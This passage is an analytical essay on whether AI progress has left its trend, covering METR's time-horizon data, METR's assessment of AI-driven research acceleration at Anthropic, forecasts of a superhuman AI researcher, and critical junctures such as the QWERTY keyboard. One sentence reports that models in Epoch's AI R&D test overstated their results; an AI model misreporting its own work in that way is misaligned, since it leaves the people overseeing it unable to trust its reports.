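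Ge and colleagues also proposed that an AI model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that when several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then levels off. On this account, gains in reasoning kept the horizon growing as gains in basic ability slowed, but gains in reasoning would also slow after June 2026 unless a new breakthrough replaced them.

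The next table shows what happened, with dates from METR and later horizons from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | METR published its horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last in the fitted data | November 2025 | 2.7 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

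Claude Opus 4.5 was above the ceiling seven weeks before the paper's date, although its wide error range still included values below three hours. The later models leave little doubt that the simple S-curve was wrong. METR's November update also contradicts the forecast of a slowdown after June 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models' time horizon had reached about a work week and was still doubling every 3.6 months.

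Exponential forecasts did better but were still too low. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have given about 3.6 hours by late February 2026, and a doubling every four months about 4.5 hours.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives a paper by "a team from Wharton" first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). This is almost certainly the paper by Ge and colleagues, since two of its three authors work at the Wharton School and its date, data and forecast match Alexander's description. The runners-up are forecasts that solar power's growth would slow and that falling birth rates would level off.

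Alexander is right about the forecast but a little hard on the paper. Ge and colleagues said they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data could not rule out a plateau. That was reasonable, since an S-curve well below its midpoint is nearly identical to an exponential, and METR warns that small changes in the data can then greatly change the estimated ceiling. They were less reasonable in concluding from the same data that the midpoint had already passed.

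### Alexander's rule for how long a trend will last

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For example, the speed record for aircraft levelled off when the last kind of engine reached its limits and no government wanted to pay for a better one. For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, by which the trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

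The rule follows from assuming that we come upon the trend at a random point in its life. Any share of its life is then equally likely to have passed. If it has lasted t years so far, it will last at least s more only if the share that has passed is at most t/(t + s), and the chance of that is

t / (t + s)

Alexander counts AI's current trend from 2019, so it has lasted seven years (t = 7). Its chance of lasting at least two more years is 7/9, which leaves the 22 percent chance of ending sooner that Alexander gives. Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to human history, puts that chance at 20 percent. The trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years. The average under this formula is infinite, because a few trends would last extremely long, so seven years is not the average, although Alexander calls it that.

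The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed. If the current trend began in April 2024, it had lasted only about two years when Alexander wrote, and it had a 50 percent chance of ending within two more. The rule does not determine whether to count the trend as seven years of exponential growth or two years of faster growth.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. A trend can also end by speeding up, so even a correct 22 percent would not be the chance of a plateau. The rule is a sensible answer to anyone who assumes growth must stop just when they are looking at it, but it is too crude to use for planning.

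Forecasts based on causes can go wrong too, but they give people something to check. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth since 2024, about tenfold a year instead of threefold, to companies using a rising share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. That share can't rise forever, so the post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

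### Early-warning signals

The methods above can find a break only after it has happened, but ecologists have looked for signs that come before one. A lake that receives more and more fertiliser can stay clear for years and then quickly turn murky, and it may stay murky even if the pollution falls again. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues described how many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a tipping point.

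Suppose that a system has a normal state, and that a share ρ of any deviation from it remains after one time step:

x(t + 1) = ρ · x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the deviation and e is a new random disturbance. The system is stable while ρ is below 1 and tips when ρ reaches 1. As ρ rises, the effects of each disturbance last longer and accumulate.

| ρ | Time steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance, as a multiple of the variance of e |
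|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An observer can therefore watch for two signals: a rising correlation between each value and the next, and a rising variance. The same arithmetic applies to Fermi's reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.9 times the size of the last, half of an added burst is gone after about seven generations, but if the ratio is 0.99, that takes 69 generations. As the ratio approaches 1, the radiation takes longer to settle after each movement of the rod, so an operator can tell that the critical point is near before reaching it.

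Early warnings require a lot of data. An analyst needs about 126 observations from each period to tell a ρ of 0.5 from a ρ of 0.7 at the usual standard. Epoch's index had 17 records in four years. The observations also have to be frequent enough to catch the recovery, so yearly figures can't show one that takes only days.

The signals work only when a system loses its stability gradually. A large enough shock can push it into a different state while ρ is still low, and a smooth cause with an abrupt effect, like the 100-step task, involves no loss of stability. The signals also don't work on a series of records, since a record can't fall and then recover. For AI research, the closest equivalent to Fermi's test would be to give some teams a temporary boost in computing power and measure how long the extra progress lasted.

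Results for social and technological series are mixed. Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues reported in 2016 that American stock markets did not recover more slowly before major crashes, although prices became more variable. In the same year, Sean Downey and colleagues found both slower recovery and greater variability in estimates of Neolithic European populations before they collapsed. Chris Boulton and colleagues have looked for slower recovery in the British market for used electric cars, where it would suggest that petrol cars are losing their dominance.

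Studies of past collapses start from known cases, so they don't show how often the same signals are false alarms. The evidence so far justifies watching for these signals in markets with daily data, but gives no reason to expect them to appear before a change in AI progress.

### What a detected break leaves open

Even if everyone agreed that AI progress doubled in speed in April 2024, we would still not know how much depended on anybody's decisions at the time. Perhaps OpenAI brought reasoning models forward by several years, or perhaps another company would have released one a month later. The date, the two slopes and the Bayes factor would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, we would need to know how close other companies were to the same idea and what a delay would have changed.

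## Whether AI progress has left its trend

AI companies can notice a change of pace before anyone else because they test their models before releasing them. In 2026 researchers from METR studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, with the company's permission, and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Several forecasters then predicted earlier dates. Figures on the everyday work of AI agents at OpenAI and Google look less dramatic, and national statistics show no large effect.

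### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

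Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR estimates "around twice", but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and that other factors contributed in late 2025. This fits Amodei's remark in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by only 15 to 20 percent. But if the pace has been roughly double since October 2025, METR's guess also implies that the other factors happened to fade about as fast as AI's contribution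 grew.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

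The public evidence that the pace rose is therefore much better than the public evidence about why it rose. A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), provides some support for AI's role. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment strengthens this finding, but it may not apply to most research, because a script's running time is unusually easy to measure and few research questions give such quick feedback.

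### A jump or a new slope

In METR's data, the scores of unreleased models keep rising faster than the old trend. This rules out the possibility that Anthropic's scores jumped once and then continued at the old rate, which would not be a trend break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks one could defend that reading from the public models alone, with the jump at Claude Mythos.

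A jump and a steeper slope can occur together, however. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader of METR's report redraws its chart in several ways. If the trend jumps at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the steeper slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos, to allow time for the model to help with research, the ratio is 1.69. The reader suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

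A slope that keeps rising would remove the coincidence about the causes, since the pace would have risen as AI contributed more. It would also be more worrying than a single break, because it would suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. But there are only a handful of models, and the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### One acceleration or two

Epoch's index had already shown the pace of AI progress doubling around April 2024. If it doubled again in late 2025, AI would now be improving about four times as fast as in 2023. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist doubts this in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024.

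In this account, the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Its models began improving faster when it started large-scale training of reasoning models, and they then led the field, so the record for the whole industry followed OpenAI's curve. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when they accelerated by a similar factor and Anthropic caught up. Each company would then have accelerated once, perhaps for the same reason, and the second acceleration would be little evidence that AI is improving itself.

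Epoch's public scores are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, scored 166. That gain of 16 points in a little over a year is close to the 15.5 points a year that Epoch measured after the 2024 break. If the whole industry had doubled its pace again, the gain should have been over 30 points. Companies keep stronger models to themselves, but a constant delay between building and releasing them would not change the slope.

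The catch-up account may not fit Anthropic's earlier pace. The trend line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, which puts that earlier pace at about 15. If these points are the same size as Epoch's, Anthropic was already matching the industry's record pace before October 2025, and catching up with OpenAI's 2024 acceleration could not explain why it then doubled its pace. However, the two indexes may use different tests, so their points may not be comparable.

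A change in training methods gives a company a one-time increase in speed. If AI's help with research is causing the acceleration instead, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

### How much faster must researchers be?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and better algorithms. Their growth rates on a logarithmic scale then add up:

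g = g_algorithms + g_compute

If g doubles while g_compute stays the same, progress in algorithms must speed up by a factor of

2 + g_compute / g_algorithms

This is 3 if the two had contributed equally, and 2.5 if algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. To make progress 2.5 times as fast with no extra compute, labour would have to become 2.5², or about 6, times as productive. To make it 3 times as fast, labour would have to become 9 times as productive. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the required increase in productivity to roughly 10 times.

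Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that labour has an exponent of 0.5. To produce a factor of 2.5, labour would need to be only 3.7 times as productive if the exponent were 0.7, but 21 times as productive if it were 0.3. The employees' figure is also self-reported, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

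### Anthropic's own threshold

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what the company's models can do, commits Anthropic to watching for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

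In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

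In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic first said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models.

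The announcement is therefore a forecast by a company with unusually good information, and gives little independent evidence that the trend has already broken. More careful measurement of the existing models could not have settled the question either, since METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below the threshold. Counting expectations toward the threshold makes sense for a safety policy, because a company that waited for proof might act too late.

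### The AI Futures Project changes its forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its researchers responded to METR within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

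The forecast is for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all office work before 2028.

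They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
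| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. The last row has a further problem. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November, so the February date comes from the few runs that happened to match. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

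An outcome that was so unlikely under a model is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement, or both. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 60 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. A forecaster who started at 4 percent should then move to only 11 percent. To accept METR's figure, as the group did, the forecaster has to decide that the 4 percent was badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues say that their model failed and explore why, without reaching a firm conclusion.

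In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson draws a more cautious lesson. He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to, because a large increase in labour came with only about two years' worth of gains on the index.

A shortage of computing power could stop the loop at the second step. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute, but doesn't test the more moderate view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson has become more confident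 that full automation will come soon, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. That seems about right, because a speed-up while people still direct the research is weak evidence of what happens once AI does all of it.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Being surprised by AI is different from seeing a trend break, as a review of past forecasts shows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

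| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
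| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

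Todd attributes his errors to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. Most of these misses therefore confirm that the 2024 break was lasting, and can be explained without another break.

METR's time horizon also left its long-run trend but stayed close to its more recent one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for faster growth. By November the best models had reached about a work week. The horizon had been doubling every four months since late 2024, and at that rate the 4.8 hours of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would grow to about 38 hours a year later.

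In the spring, Understanding AI warned that the measure's ceiling might explain the apparent acceleration, but METR has since added longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Those errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but they never changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. The analysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would affect the trend's slope.

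### Real work at OpenAI and Google

Tests may be a poor guide to ordinary research. In November, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's horizon with data on what AI agents accomplish inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the horizon at 80 percent success estimated from index scores was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

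Naam also compares the company figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable model available on 1 September. That's 133 times OpenAI's figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares like with like, but it's still very large. Naam attributes it to the way researchers build tests, since they need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

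In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments. OpenAI's November 2026 report with the same main title measured how often agents finish tasks without human help.

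EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The first two rows of the next table show its figures by task length. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve to those figures, treating the two length bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

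| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

With only two points for each month, this fit is rough, and the last row extends it to much shorter tasks than the data cover. Still, 16 minutes is reassuringly close to the 12 minutes behind Naam's comparison. The fit also suggests why optimists and sceptics can read the same report so differently. The length of task that agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, while the length they complete 80% of the time grew by less than a third.

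Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a researcher who can quickly check its work and try again, but much less useful to a company that wants to hand over a whole job.

Part of the shortfall may come from the tasks. Naam lists the objection that some may be impossible. If 15 percent of them can't be completed, for whatever reason, an agent has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, and Naam rightly complains that the company has not published comparable data.

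Epoch AI tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method.

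This does not contradict METR, which itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI can double a company's pace by writing code and running experiments while people supply the main ideas. But the forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027 require AI to supply the ideas as well, and Epoch's test is more relevant to whether it can.

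### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Naam. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even rapid progress in AI methods will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate three stages: researchers improve the methods, companies build products from them, and people and organisations adopt the products. The last two stages are slow because companies have to find out what works, reorganise and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes can hurt someone.

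Todd noted in October 2026 that AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, which is what he and most forecasters had expected. The small share of tasks done with AI may explain why. If AI helps with 5.7 percent of work tasks and saves a quarter of the time on each, it saves about 1.4 percent of all working time, which is less than American incomes grow in an ordinary year.

Productivity statistics would be slow to show a moderate effect from AI. Suppose that yearly productivity growth typically strays by one percentage point from its average. If AI adds half a point a year, it takes 16 years before the extra growth is twice as large as the error in the average. If it adds a full point, it takes four years, and if it adds two points, it takes one. So the lack of a visible effect is good evidence against an economic explosion that has already begun, but almost no evidence against a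 contribution of half a point.

Revenue, a faster-moving measure of adoption, fits the idea of slow change less well. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in the first part of 2026. Much of this apparent break comes from a faster-growing company making up more of the total. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

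Growth this fast can't last long. The two companies' $100 billion in annual revenue is about a third of a percent of the American economy. If it kept growing eightfold a year, it would pass a fifth of the economy within two years. Either revenue growth will soon slow sharply, or adoption will be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Their argument is also weakest inside the AI companies, where the people who build the technology are the first to use it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day. An intelligence explosion would need rapid adoption in only a few laboratories, so hospitals and banks could take decades to follow without slowing it.

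### Which series are on trend

Whether AI progress has left its trend depends on the data series and the starting date. The table compares each series with its pace in 2024 and 2025, after the first acceleration, and lists the 2027 figures that would be most informative.

| Series | Compared with its pace in 2024 and 2025 | What to watch in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best public models | Close to trend | Whether the record rises by about 16 points or about 30 |
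| Anthropic's internal index | Probably off trend, about 1.9 times as fast | Whether the slope stays constant or keeps rising |
| METR's time horizon at 50 percent success | Close to trend | Whether the doubling time stays near four months |
| OpenAI's internal tasks | Too short a record to say | Whether the task length at 80 percent success starts to grow quickly |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | Off trend for the total, on trend for each company | Whether Anthropic keeps growing tenfold once it earns most of the total |
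| US output and employment | No large effect | Whether productivity growth rises by two points or more |

The first and third series are clearly off the trend in data from before 2024. The case for a second break depends almost entirely on one company's internal scores and on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have read.

The first row could settle much of the dispute quickly. With a typical error of 2 points per model and a new record every three months, six months of data would distinguish a rise of 30 points a year from one of 16. If the industry's record is still rising by about 16 points a year in mid-2027, the catch-up account becomes much more likely, and the forecasts of a superhuman researcher that year will look too early. If it is rising by 30, Anthropic's acceleration has spread to the best public models.

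Even 30 points a year would not prove that AI was the cause. To establish that, companies would have to publish what Anthropic redacted or run a larger version of METR's experiment, with some research teams using the newest models and others using models from a year earlier. Repeating Epoch's test with a human method too recent for the models to know would show whether AI has begun to supply ideas. If AI still achieves only a small part of the human method's gain at the end of 2027, people will remain the bottleneck regardless of how fast code is written.

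## Whether choices made in a short period last

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI would improve in 2027 still couldn't tell whether the decisions people make that year will matter in 2050. Most decisions lose their effect over time, as when new managers reorganise companies or new parliaments repeal old laws. Anyone who calls a period pivotal even though it stays on trend has to identify a lasting effect.

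### Critical junctures

The political science paper *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some later outcome. Laws, customs and organisations normally limit what leaders can do. During a juncture these limits loosen, and leaders' choices start a path-dependent process that limits everyone afterwards.

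"Short" means short compared with how long the effects last. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome that historians observe a century later, but not for one they observe the following year. The definition also requires naming an institution, because a year that transforms a country's political parties may leave its courts untouched.

Capoccia and Kelemen do not count a tipping point as a critical juncture if a slow, cumulative cause brings it about. When pressure builds steadily, the outcome becomes a little more likely every year, and no short period offers unusual influence over it. For example, if AI becomes able to replace human researchers in 2028 because computing power has risen steadily for decades, 2028 would be a critical juncture only if people also had options that year that they lacked before and would lose afterwards.

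Two episodes in European law show the difference between a critical juncture and a step that was only important. The Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, included a clause that let national courts ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. The clause brought the court a steady flow of cases, from which the judges built something close to a federal constitution. To do so, they also needed the court's rulings in 1963 and 1964 that European law gives rights directly to individuals and overrides national law. But the judges had a lasting motive to make these rulings and plenty of cases to make them in, so they might well have made them later. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore count the clause as a critical juncture but doubt that the rulings were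 one.

A critical juncture can also end with no change. Leaders may come close to choosing a radical option and then restore the old order. Between the world wars, several European governments faced strong extremist movements and made decisions that helped keep democracy alive. Researchers who study only the democracies that collapsed can't tell which decisions determined whether a democracy survived. The Cuban missile crisis, which had no visible effect on growth, may have been a juncture of this kind.

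It also matters whether people or accidents decide the outcome. In Brian Arthur's island story, a dog running into the road could settle which side everyone drives on. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe politicians often settled it. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, after some years of uncertainty, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and other countries. Even when the future is wide open, people may be unable to steer it if accidents, rather than officials, decide the outcome.

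### Scoring the typewriter keyboard

Capoccia and Kelemen use two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how much likelier the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up nearly certain. The temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. One way to combine them is

score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) · ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The logarithm keeps events from scoring highest merely because they are very old.

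The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous technology that people may have become stuck with. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners developed the layout in Milwaukee around 1870, and the gunmaker Remington put it on sale in 1874. Other makers sold different layouts. In 1888 Frank McGurrin, who had memorised Remington's keyboard and typed without looking, won a well-publicised speed contest against a typist on a rival machine. By the mid-1890s the American industry was converging on QWERTY.

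Suppose the juncture lasted from 1888 to 1895, and take today's use of QWERTY as the outcome, 131 years later. If the chance that QWERTY would become the lasting standard rose from 30 to 95 percent in those seven years, the score is

(0.95 − 0.30) / (1 − ln 0.95) · ln(131/7) ≈ 1.8

If Remington's early lead had already made the chance 80 percent by 1888, the score is only 0.4, even though every recorded event is the same. The probabilities are guesses, and Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to actually calculate scores. The formula is useful because people who use it have to say which probability they disagree about.

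A high score shows that a choice lasted, but not that it mattered. The keep-right rule would score well, yet France would probably be much the same if its drivers kept left. We would need to know what people lost by settling on QWERTY before calling the years around 1890 pivotal for more than keyboards.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

The economic historian Paul David thought people had lost a lot by staying with the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), he described how offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, while typists learned it because offices had the machines. Makers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn them, so makers adapted the machines to the typists. In 1936, August Dvorak patented a layout that puts the most common letters on the middle row. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which faster typing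 on Dvorak's layout covered the cost of retraining within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's study poorly designed and pointed out that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war. In a 1956 government study by Earle Strong, typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed about 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then gave further training to these typists and to a group of QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY group improved more. Later ergonomic studies mostly put Dvorak's advantage at a few percent.

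If retraining takes Strong's 100 hours and the new keyboard is 5 percent faster, a typist would need to use it for 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. That is about a year of full-time typing, or more than five years at an hour a day. Most people who already know QWERTY are therefore sensible to keep it.

Liebowitz and Margolis later sorted cases of path dependence into three kinds, according to what people could have known. In the first, an early choice lasts although the alternatives were just as good. In the second, the choice proves worse for reasons that nobody could have foreseen. In the third, people knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching but still didn't adopt it. They counted only the third kind as market failure, and argued that it should be rare because anybody who sees a better standard can make money by organising the switch. David answered that path dependence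 means only that history affects the outcome, whether or not the outcome is inefficient.

Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about efficiency, and QWERTY is poor evidence that markets lock in much worse technologies. But it is still good evidence that a standard can outlive its original reasons, since people use a layout from mechanical typewriters on phone screens, where showing a different one would be easy. The argument about profit applies only where somebody can pay for the switch, so it doesn't cover Stalin's rule, because nobody could have made money by paying him to give up power.

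### Collingridge's dilemma

People often have to choose a technology before anyone can know its faults. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know which changes it will need. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads.

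A simple model shows when people can do most. A government must choose between two designs, and picks the better one with probability q. A share s of the technology is still open to change. If the right choice gains one unit and the wrong one loses one, the expected gain is

(2q − 1) · s

At the start everything is open, so s is 1, but the government can only guess, so q is one half and the expected gain is zero. At the end q is 1 but s is 0, so the gain is again zero. If 2q − 1 rises steadily from 0 to 1 over twenty years while s falls steadily from 1 to 0, the gain peaks at 0.25 in year 10.

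In this model, influence peaks even though the technology's growth rate does not change. The peak is broad, since the gain stays above three quarters of its maximum from year 5 to year 15. It would be much narrower if options closed suddenly. MacAskill's argument that influence rises as people learn more covers only q, and the result changes when s also falls.

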